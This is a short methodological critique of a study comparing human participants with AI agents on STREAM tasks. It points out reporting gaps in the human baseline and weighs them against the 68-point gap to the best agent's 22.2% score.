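Of the STREAM items, the study reports the number of people, their background, the time limit and the tools. It leaves out how the researchers recruited and motivated participants, and how long participants typically took. The description of the human test also omits who or what marked the answers.

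In addition, people attempted only tasks with a reference answer, while the agents' overall scores include open-ended tasks such as writing a forum post. The best agent in the study, running on GPT-5.1, completed 22.2% of all tasks. The 68-point gap between its score and the human score is much too large for any of these details to explain, so people like the participants were clearly better than that agent.

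The details will matter once an agent scores 85% or 92%. Hsu and colleagues could clarify most of them without new attempts by publishing each person's result on each task. If three people did attempt each task, the data would also show how often the three agreed.
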